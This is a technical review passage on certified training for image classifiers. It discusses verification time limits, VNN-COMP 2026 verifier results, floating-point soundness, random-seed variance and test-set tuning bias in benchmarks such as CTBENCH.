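Kaulen and colleagues conclude from their test that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of raising certified accuracy through ever longer time limits. Long limits restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters, and they add little information if 100 seconds is enough to tell two methods apart. Quick verification also matters in practice, because a certificate covers one input and a user who wants guarantees for new images has to run the verifier on each of them.

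The argument for long limits in final results is that certified accuracy is supposed to measure robustness, and a shorter limit makes it depend more on how easy a network is to verify. This can bias comparisons. The 300-second limit in Kaulen's architecture experiment, for example, may have favoured small networks. The evidence for a 100-second limit comes from four existing training methods and from CNN7 networks, for most of which verification finishes quickly. A new method that produces less regular networks could need more time, and a short limit would then hide its advantage, as interval bounds hide MTL-IBP's.

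These positions conflict less than they seem to, because short limits suit the many runs used to select settings, while long limits suit the few networks that end up in the results table. Kaulen and colleagues used only incomplete verifiers when selecting settings. Reporting certified accuracy at both 100 and 1,000 seconds would take no extra computation, because a single run with the longer limit records when each proof finished.

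### Six networks that strain current verifiers

The number of timeouts is also worth reporting, as six networks from the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, show. The competition has been held every year since 2020, and the organisers run all the tools themselves on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new benchmark that Kaulen built from these six networks, which were trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified images, which gives the highest certified accuracy that a perfect verifier could reach. All figures are percentages.

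| Dataset and radius | Network | Natural | Certified | Timed out | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
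| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 2/255, the standard CNN7's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide one's, but the verifier times out more than twice as often on the wide network. The true share of robust images is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one, so either could be more robust. The certified accuracies show only that the standard network is easier to prove robust with this verifier and time limit.

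Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. They used about 830 hours of computation and produced no verdict.

For the competition, Kaulen drew ten images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken: two that took under 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. The 60 instances shared a total limit of six hours, an average of six minutes each. The tools did as follows:

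| Tool | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Solved, of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACT and CORA also entered, but the results omit tools that timed out on every instance.

Even the winner left 22 of the 60 instances unsolved. Since 36 of the 60 had originally taken over 100 seconds or timed out, it must have solved at least 14 of those. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

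SuperSimple is the most informative entry for certified training. Kaulen made it deliberately basic. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a neuron. It found as many counterexamples as the two leading tools but produced no proofs. Running without a GPU may have prevented some proofs, but the pattern fits the *CTBENCH* results, where an ordinary attack finds many of the failures on MTL-IBP networks, while the proofs depend heavily on branch and bound.

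The spread from 27 proofs to 6 is much wider than the gap between MN-BaB and OVAL, which agreed almost perfectly. Much of this difference comes from the selection of images, since the competition set consists mostly of hard cases, whereas 95% of runs on the full test sets finished within the limit. PyRAT and NeuralSAT may also be weaker on these networks than either verifier in the *CTBENCH* comparison. Researchers who use a less common verifier should therefore check it against an established one before comparing certified accuracies.

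### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

All of this assumes the certificates are correct. A verifier's mathematics uses exact real numbers, but programs usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Each neuron in CNN7's large linear layer adds 32,768 products, and the order may depend on the hardware. If the computed lower bound on a margin is barely positive, rounding alone may have pushed it above zero.

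A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of floating-point soundness, but only on a CPU, and the fastest verifiers depend on GPUs.

Le and Cao summarise earlier evidence that verifiers can give wrong or inconsistent results. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 how to find counterexamples to false robustness claims and how to construct networks that exploit incomplete verifiers. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark in 2025 to provoke floating-point errors, and 3% of the verifiers' verdicts on it were wrong. Because its problems were designed to cause trouble, this figure does not estimate the error rate on ordinary test images. The organisers of the 2025 competition found that the same verification run could give different results on different hardware.

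Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues checked every counterexample's input exactly and ran it through one fixed program. If the output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. The organisers concede that the verdict can still depend on how the network is executed when margins are that close to zero.

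Under these rules, α,β-CROWN had 3,164 correct results and one incorrect result in the main track. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum 58 and Agate 955, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. These counts mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, for example, blames a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Agate was the only tool penalized on the certified-training benchmark.

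The one error by α,β-CROWN came from a benchmark built with counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. If the verifier made mistakes equally often on ordinary images, about two of the MTL-IBP network's 6,441 certificates in *CTBENCH* would be false. That is 0.02 percentage points of certified accuracy, and far fewer images than timeouts affect.

But the organisers can detect a false proof only if they know the right answer or some tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark consists of 200 instances on small vision transformers, and its designers had removed nearly all instances for which an attack could find a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the organisers had little chance of detecting false ones on this benchmark, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

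A verifier usually provides no proof that others can check when it reports that a network is robust, whereas a counterexample can be checked by running the network once. Some verifier developers have begun to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to require such proofs from every tool in the competition.

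## Random seeds and tuning on the test set

Two groups can use the same method, network, schedule and verifier and still report different certified accuracies, because training involves random choices. The score also depends on which images are in the test set and on how many results the researchers chose from before publishing one. Each effect can be as large as the gaps between the leading methods.

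### Three sources of error

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In certified training, it determines the initial weights, the order of the images, how the program crops and flips them, and where each attack starts. Changing the seed therefore produces a different network. Kaulen and colleagues point out that GPU computations vary enough between runs to cause noticeable differences even with a fixed seed.

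The finite test set causes error even if nobody retrains the network. Suppose a verifier can certify a share p of all images of the kind in the dataset. On n randomly drawn images, the measured share has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.64 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.48 percentage points, so a measured 64% is compatible with a true share from about 63% to 65%. The error is almost the same at 35%, a typical result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and falls to 0.24 points at 94%, a typical result for MNIST at 0.3. With only 100 test images and p = 0.64, the error is 4.8 points.

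Picking the best of several results inflates the score. If a method's runs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of three lies on average 0.85σ above the mean, the best of ten 1.54σ, and the best of a hundred 2.51σ. With σ = 0.4 points, the best of three runs overstates the method's mean score by 0.34 points on average. The best of three also varies more than the average of the same runs, with a standard deviation of 0.75σ compared with 0.58σ.

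### Comparing two networks on the same images

Everyone in this field uses the same test images, and an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for another. Much of the sampling error therefore cancels when two networks' scores are compared. If researchers instead tested the networks on separate samples of 10,000 images, the two standard errors of 0.48 points would combine to 0.68 points, and a gap would have to exceed about 1.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

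A paired comparison tests two networks on the same n images, and only the images that exactly one network certifies affect the gap in certified accuracy. If network A alone certifies b images and network B alone certifies c, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard deviation is roughly √(b + c)/n.

Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks succeed on each CIFAR-10 test image. Their counts imply that an average pair of networks disagrees on about 1,509 images at 2/255 and 1,120 at 8/255. The gap between two such networks then has a standard deviation of 0.39 points at 2/255 and 0.33 at 8/255, so it becomes significant at about 0.76 and 0.66 points. A one-point lead at 2/255 would be significant, but it would not be if each network were tested on a separate sample of images.

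In the main *CTBENCH* results at 2/255, MTL-IBP certifies 20 more images than STAPS. If the two networks' results differ as often as those of the average pair, MTL-IBP certifies about 765 images that STAPS does not, STAPS certifies about 745 that MTL-IBP does not, and chance alone would produce differences of around 39. A lead of 20 would be significant only if their results differed on about 100 images or fewer.

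Most papers report only totals, so readers cannot make a paired comparison with a published result. Listing the outcome for each image would make this possible. But a paired test only compares two trained networks, and retraining with both methods might reverse which one is better.

### What three seeds show

Mao and colleagues ran each method with three seeds to measure the effect of retraining. The table gives the mean certified accuracy and standard deviation, in percent. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The last three rows therefore pool the six methods on each benchmark and show the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level.

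| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.17 ± 0.05 | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
| SABR | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
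| STAPS | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.31 ± 0.06 | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Gap needed, single runs | 0.18 | 0.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Gap needed, three-run averages | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

These thresholds treat the test set as fixed, so they leave out the error that new images would add. With 15 pairs of methods on each benchmark, a gap just above its threshold may also be due to chance.

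At 2/255, the three leading methods are indistinguishable in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's published lead over STAPS is 0.26 points, but their three-seed averages differ by only 0.04. Its lead over SABR is 0.40 points in the published results and 0.38 in the averages, half the gap needed for significance. All three methods are more than 2 points ahead of TAPS and more than 8 ahead of IBP, well above that threshold.

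MTL-IBP does have higher natural accuracy than the other two leaders. It averages 78.91%, against 77.82% for SABR and 76.88% for STAPS, and the standard deviations are all below 0.3 points.

At 8/255, CROWN-IBP is clearly behind. The other five methods lie within 0.43 points of each other, so their ranking is not meaningful. STAPS has the highest average, although MTL-IBP has the highest score in the main results. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS leads IBP by only 0.08 points. At 0.1, it leads by 0.25 points, which is small but more than variation between seeds can explain.

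MTL-IBP's lead of more than 5 points on TinyImageNet is too large to be explained by seed variation. But repeating runs with different seeds only shows whether a result is stable at the chosen settings. SABR's result of 21.14 ± 0.20 varies little, yet more seeds would not have revealed the 28.86% that Kaulen and colleagues reached with other settings.

Shi and colleagues found a similar spread on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.38 points for CNN7 over five runs. The spread can vary a lot between architectures. For ordinary IBP on MNIST at 0.4, the standard deviation was 0.09 points with CNN7 and 0.94 with ResNeXt, so a spread measured on one architecture should not be used as the error bar for another.

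The main *CTBENCH* results use one fixed seed for every method, but a shared seed can still favor some methods over others. The methods have different losses, so their training runs diverge after the first weight update, and a seed that works well for SABR may work poorly for IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues also retrained the networks on their fronts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and they treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. This threshold is too lenient, because single runs of two equally good methods that both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points will differ by more than that almost half the time.

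### Best-of-three reporting

According to Mao and colleagues, the literature results are the best of three seeds. Given the pooled standard deviation at 2/255, choosing the best of three raises the score by about 0.36 points on average. Someone who runs the published settings once should therefore expect a slightly lower score, even if the code is correct.

If every paper reported its best run, the bias would largely cancel in comparisons between published results. It would cancel only partly between methods whose results vary by different amounts from run to run. At 2/255, reporting the best of three runs would add about 0.58 points to IBP and 0.08 to TAPS, if the estimated standard deviations are right. The bias does not cancel at all when researchers compare the best of their own runs with a single rerun of a baseline.

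The well-known IBP result of 34.97% at 8/255 is the best of five runs. Shi and colleagues reported both the mean, 34.42%, and the best run, explaining that earlier papers had not repeated their main experiments. The other four runs average 34.28%. Later papers copied the best run, which was reasonable when their own results were also the best of several. MTL-IBP's published 35.44% is 0.47 points above IBP's best run and 1.02 above its mean, so using the mean as the baseline more than doubles the apparent gain.

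Mao and colleagues compare their three-seed averages with these literature results, which puts their library at a disadvantage. They conclude that the improvements are significant, in most cases by more than three standard deviations. For certified accuracy, the improvement exceeds three standard deviations in 15 of the 30 comparisons, none of them at 8/255. The gains for IBP and CROWN-IBP at 2/255, about 2.5 and 2.7 points, are far too large to be due to seeds, though part of them may come from a stronger verifier.

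### Ten seeds with ordinary training

Le and Cao report much larger seed effects. They trained ten small residual networks, identical except for the seed, on MNIST, and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the frost images. Then they ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several radii. To check whether the same seeds do well on different images, they also split the 100 images in half and computed the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves.

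| Dataset | Radius | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
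| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The MNIST networks had almost identical test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness at a perturbation radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart in certified robustness.

Le and Cao then collected the largest gain in certified robustness from each of 11 papers, none of which reported confidence intervals. The gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing because retraining with another seed could change a result by more than that.

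The measurements are credible, but they do not support this conclusion about certified training. The networks were trained with standard training, which does nothing to make them robust or easy to verify. The MNIST radii are also far below the usual 0.1 and 0.3, in a narrow range where certified robustness falls sharply. The mean drops by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore means that the radius at which networks lose their robustness varies by about 0.001, a seventh of the radius tested. The difference between seeds is real, but testing at a fixed radius in this range magnifies it.

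In certified training, certified accuracy falls much more slowly as the radius grows. The MTL-IBP results in *CTBENCH* differ by 4.8 points per 1/255 of radius. At that rate, changing a radius of 2/255 by a seventh would change the score by only about 1.4 points, although a single network's score may fall faster.

Two of the 11 papers introduced CROWN-IBP and SABR, for which Le and Cao list gains of 9.85 and 7.26 points. The largest standard deviations that Mao and colleagues measured for the same two methods are 0.58 and 0.62 points, less than a tenth of those gains.

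The stopping rule may have added to the variation on MNIST. Networks that took longer to reach 99.4% accuracy also trained for longer, which may affect robustness even when accuracy is the same. The five-minute time limit may also have added to the variation.

The evidence from the frost images is weaker. If each image were certified independently at random, scores on 100 images would have a standard deviation of four to five points, and the observed standard deviations are only slightly higher at five of the six radii. Le and Cao ran their significance test at the remaining radius, where the standard deviation is 11.8 points. They found that it exceeds the second-largest gain, 8.5 points, with a p-value of 0.0456, but a p-value just under 0.05 is unremarkable when the radius tested is the most extreme of six.

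The low correlations on the frost images are also weak evidence about whether a seed that is lucky on one set of images will be lucky on another. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is not distinguishable from zero. And if 0.31 is the true value for halves of 50 images, the Spearman–Brown formula for lengthening a test predicts a correlation of 0.99 between two sets of 10,000. On MNIST, where the networks differ a lot, the lucky ones did equally well on both halves.

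Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed, which they regard as a form of tuning after the evaluation. They are right when the goal is to compare methods. But someone who needs a single network to deploy can reasonably train ten and keep the best, as long as the reported score comes from images that weren't used to choose it.

The recommendation to report confidence intervals is sounder than the comparison used to support it. In certified training, seed effects could explain today's leads of a few tenths of a point, but not gains of seven or ten points.

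### Choosing settings by their test score

Test-set tuning also selects the best of several results, usually many more than three. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which introduced MTL-IBP, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) say they tuned directly on the evaluation sets. They call this "seemingly standard practice" and cite four earlier papers, including those that introduced IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR. They did it for fairness, because a method tuned on separate data would be at a disadvantage against published results tuned on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments for the same reason, although they call the practice "clearly problematic".

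A setting can score highest in such a search because it is good, because its training run was lucky, or because it happens to suit the 10,000 test images. If 100 settings were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest score would be about a point too high. Real searches include many settings that are too poor to score highest, so the usual bias is probably smaller.

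The *CTBENCH* results show signs of selection for a lucky seed. The main results use one fixed seed, and their certified accuracy is higher than the three-seed average in 23 of the 30 combinations of method and benchmark. Without selection, about 15 would be expected. The average excess on CIFAR-10 is 0.27 points at 2/255 and 0.18 at 8/255. If the fixed seed is also one of the three, its lead over the average of the other two is 1.5 times as large. These figures reflect only luck in training, because the repeated runs used the same test images.

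Retraining also showed that some settings on the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues had been lucky. Averaged over three seeds, they were worse than others on both natural and certified accuracy, so they no longer belonged on a front. Equally good settings with an unlucky first run may have dropped out of the search. Kaulen's team argues that this does not undermine their results, partly because the networks never saw the test set during training. However, the search used the test images to choose the settings.

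### Holding out a fifth of the training data

The standard remedy is a validation set, a part of the training data that researchers use only for choosing settings. For CIFAR-10 at both radii, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training images and repeated the whole search using scores on those images. They then verified the selected networks on the test set with the usual limit of 1,000 seconds.

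At 2/255, the front tuned on the test set dominated the one tuned on validation data for every method, meaning that for each validation-tuned network, some test-tuned network was at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. The same was true almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen's team concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise.

The experiment changes the amount of training data as well as the images used for selection. Holding out 20% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 40,000 for training. With the same number of epochs and a batch size of 512, it also cuts the weight updates per epoch from 98 to 79. Retraining with the selected settings on all 50,000 images before testing would fix this. Kaulen and colleagues do not mention doing so, and they describe going straight from the search to verification. If they did not retrain,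 the validation-tuned front would probably have been worse even without any bias from test-set tuning, because its networks were trained on less data.

Certified accuracy seems to depend on the amount of training data. In one 2024 paper, among the 11 that Le and Cao surveyed, adding generated training images raised it by up to 3.95 points. We can't infer from this how much accuracy CNN7 would lose with 10,000 fewer real images, but a loss of a point or more would not be surprising.

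The search's use of incomplete verifiers also limits how much selection can have inflated certified accuracy. For the ten MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, the rank correlation between incomplete and complete scores is only 0.33, so luck on the incomplete score need not carry over to the final one. This limit does not apply to natural accuracy, because the search selected on it directly.

The share of the gap due to selection remains unknown. Retraining with the validation-tuned settings on all the data would separate the two causes without another search. With about ten settings per method, training would take at most about a day on one GPU, though verification would take longer.

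In a smaller experiment of this kind, De Palma and colleagues held out the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose one coefficient, such as MTL-IBP's α, from five values at each radius. They picked the value with the smallest sum of the ordinary loss and an estimate of the worst-case loss from branch and bound. The chosen values still gave state-of-the-art results for ReLU networks, so at least this coefficient can be tuned without the test set. But the other settings had already benefited from earlier tuning on test images, so the experiment does not show what a search that never used those images would find.

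### Does the bias change the rankings?

Tuning on the test set makes every method look better than it is, but it changes their ranking only if it helps some methods more than others. Kaulen and colleagues compared each method's validation-tuned front with its own test-tuned front, so their experiment shows that the scores are too high but not that the ranking is wrong.

A method with more settings has more chances to score well by chance. In the *CTBENCH* search at 8/255, MTL-IBP shared IBP's settings but also had three possible values of α, which raised the number of combinations from 24 to 72. If all combinations were equally good, this increase would raise the best score by about 0.15 points, more than MTL-IBP's 0.13-point lead over IBP. Mao's team narrowed the searches by judgement, so the actual gain from the extra combinations may be smaller. Kaulen's team gave every method the same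 300 training runs, which removes this particular bias.

A copied baseline can be disadvantaged in the same way if its developers tried ten settings and the new method's developers tried two hundred. The effect is too small to erase MTL-IBP's lead of more than 8 points over IBP at 2/255. It could easily change how SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP rank in certified accuracy, but variation between seeds already makes that ranking unreliable. De Palma and colleagues chose coefficients on held-out images and also found similar trade-offs for SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but mixes the logit margins instead of the losses.

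## What happened when all methods were tuned alike

Copied baselines, unequal tuning and mismatched verifiers can all make a new method look better than an old one. *CTBENCH* trained, tuned and verified six methods in the same way to try to remove these differences. IBP, the oldest of them, gained more certified accuracy than SABR or MTL-IBP on all five standard benchmarks. This removed most of MTL-IBP's lead over IBP on three benchmarks, but most of the lead remained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

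### The earlier benchmark

Li, Xie and Li (2020) had already surveyed the field in *SoK*, released a toolbox of more than 20 verification and training methods, and published a leaderboard. Their main experiment with deterministic methods compared 17 verifiers on seven architectures, the largest of which has the same layout as CNN7, and allowed 60 seconds for each of 100 test images. All the networks with certified training were trained with CROWN-IBP at its default settings, so the experiment can show which verifier suits a network but can't rank training methods.

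The project's page of full results, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, also shows that results on 100 images can be misleading. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network there has a certified accuracy of 38%, higher than any result in *CTBENCH*. But that network classified 46% of the sampled images correctly and only 40.11% of the full test set, so the sample was easier than the test set as a whole.

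The leaderboard, which is separate from this experiment, lists the highest certified accuracies in papers published up to August 2022, including 93.20% on MNIST at 0.3 and, for deterministic methods, 60.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Mao and colleagues call the benchmark outdated, citing best results of 89% and 51% in these two settings, but those figures come from the verifier experiment. A better objection to the leaderboard is that its entries are all taken from published papers, so they differ in network, verifier and tuning as well as in training method.

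The leaderboard covers some types of method that *CTBENCH* leaves out, and a few of them score higher. Mao and colleagues include only IBP-based methods because they consider these better than the alternatives in every setting. At 8/255, however, the leaderboard has a network with 40.06% certified accuracy, 4.65 points above the best *CTBENCH* result. Its neurons compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between an input and its weight, plus a constant, so changing every input by up to ε cannot change a neuron's output by more than ε. At 2/255 the same method reaches only 54.12%.

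Randomized smoothing also does better on the leaderboard than in the comparison Mao's team made with adaptive smoothing. The top entry at 2/255 is a smoothed network that reached 68.2% using extra unlabelled images. Li and colleagues also ran their own test of a smoothed network with adversarial training, on 500 images, and certified 65.0% at 2/255 and 25.4% at 8/255. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP reaches 64.41% and 35.41% at the same radii. Deterministic training therefore has a clear lead over smoothing at 8/255 but not at 2/255.

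### One library and one tuning procedure

*CTBENCH* puts the six certified training methods into one library, along with two adversarial training methods for reference. All of them minimise a loss of the form

L = (1 − w) · L_nat + w · L_rob + L_reg

L_nat is the ordinary loss and L_rob is the method's own robust loss. L_reg contains an L1 penalty as well as the temporary penalties of Shi and colleagues. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and discourages overfitting. Mao and colleagues added it to their search because networks trained with published settings often overfitted. They increased it until performance on training and validation images roughly matched.

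Every certified training method uses CNN7, the same initialisation and the same number of epochs: 70 on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MN-BaB verifies all the networks with the same time limit. The team then tuned each method over these values:

| Setting | Methods | Values tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 coefficient | all | six values from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
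| Weight w on the robust loss | all | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 |
| Training radius, relative to test radius | all | 2 on MNIST at 0.1; 1, 1.25 and 1.5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255; otherwise 1 |
| Relative box size λ | SABR, STAPS | mostly the published value, sometimes raised in steps of 0.1 |
| Weight α on the IBP loss | MTL-IBP | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 at small radii; 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 at large ones |
| Gradient scale | TAPS, STAPS | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 |

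They did not run every combination, but narrowed the search by judgement. They released the code, the chosen settings and the trained networks.

A common schedule gives each method the same number of epochs, but some methods need more computation per epoch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training took about 3 hours with IBP, 6 with MTL-IBP, 11 with SABR and 27 with STAPS on the same type of GPU. In the time one STAPS run takes, a user could train IBP with about nine different seeds or settings.

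### Published and retuned results

The table shows certified accuracy for four of the methods, with the literature result first and the *CTBENCH* result second. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 → 98.26 | 97.76 → 98.21 | 98.22 → 98.40 | 98.38 → 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 92.98 → 93.90 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 93.62 → 93.90 |
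| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 63.24 → 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 35.44 → 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 → 19.82 | 17.93 → 22.14 | 20.46 → 20.96 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

With TAPS and STAPS included, certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 combinations of method and benchmark. The average gain was 1.28 points for IBP and 1.59 for CROWN-IBP, but 0.39 for SABR and 0.61 for MTL-IBP. This difference is what one would expect if researchers tune their own new methods carefully and copy the baselines.

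On TinyImageNet, the retuning reversed the ranking of CROWN-IBP and SABR, which is several years newer. CROWN-IBP trailed SABR by 2.53 points in the published results but leads it by 1.18 in *CTBENCH*. Seed variation alone doesn't easily explain a lead that large. But the lead doesn't show that CROWN-IBP is the better method, because the later search by Kaulen and colleagues raised SABR well above both results.

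CROWN-IBP's result at 8/255, by contrast, was 0.79 points below the published one, perhaps because of the shorter schedule and the constant β. It probably understates the method, and using it as a baseline would repeat the problem *CTBENCH* was meant to solve. The published network is also preferable for TAPS at 2/255, with higher natural accuracy (75.09% against 74.44%) and higher certified accuracy (61.56% against 61.27%).

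### How much of the lead over IBP survived

Mao and colleagues illustrate the shrinking advantage with certified error. On MNIST at 0.3, the published certified error is 6.90% for IBP and 6.38% for the best newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP. This gives a relative advantage of

6.90 / 6.38 − 1 = 8.15%

In *CTBENCH* the errors are 6.20% for IBP and 6.05% for TAPS, the best of the newer methods:

6.20 / 6.05 − 1 = 2.48%

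This percentage is how much larger IBP's error is than the newer method's. Measured as a reduction from IBP's error, the advantage falls from 7.54% to 2.42%. About two thirds of it disappears with either formula. The lead falls from 52 test images to 15, which a different seed could easily reverse.

Relative error makes small gaps look large when errors are small. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP is 8.22 points, 16 times its lead on MNIST at 0.3, yet the same formula gives only 11.1%. Percentage points make the benchmarks easier to compare. In this table, the published lead again comes first and the *CTBENCH* lead second:

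| Dataset and radius | SABR over IBP, certified | MTL-IBP over IBP, certified | MTL-IBP over IBP, natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.27 → 0.14 | 0.43 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.31 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.30 → −0.12 | 0.52 → 0.10 | 1.13 → 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9.99 → 7.62 | 10.39 → 8.42 | 13.27 → 11.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.16 → 0.06 | 0.47 → 0.13 | 4.41 → 5.77 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.59 → 1.14 | 8.22 → 7.91 | 11.64 → 9.20 |

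*CTBENCH* says in its abstract that the claimed advantage of recent methods "drops significantly" once the baselines are treated fairly. In the body of the paper, Mao and colleagues make this claim for large radii. That fits the table better, although MTL-IBP also lost about three quarters of its certified lead on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. It lost almost none of its lead on TinyImageNet.

At 2/255, the certified lead shrank by 1.97 points, and IBP's switch to a stronger verifier probably accounts for 1.77 of them. Better training helped IBP and MTL-IBP about equally, so badly trained baselines don't explain the newer methods' lead at this radius.

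Comparing methods by certified accuracy alone is also misleading at 8/255. After retuning, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank to 0.13 points, but its lead in natural accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) grew to 5.77 points. A user who wants both kinds of accuracy would still choose MTL-IBP over this IBP network. Tuning IBP with natural accuracy in mind might narrow that gap, but *CTBENCH* did not try this.

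Weak baselines also affect comparisons with adversarial training. Mao and colleagues report that certified training beats PGD training on adversarial accuracy at large radii, with 94.66% against 93.83% on MNIST at 0.3 and 36.11% against 35.93% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. EDAC, the newer adversarial training method in the same library, beats both, reaching 95.02% on MNIST and 42.48% on CIFAR-10.

### Gains that cost natural accuracy

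Mao and colleagues tuned for the highest certified accuracy and regard any improvement in natural accuracy as a bonus. They say natural accuracy also increased in most cases, but the majority is narrow. Of the 26 gains in certified accuracy, 14 came with higher natural accuracy and 12 with lower.

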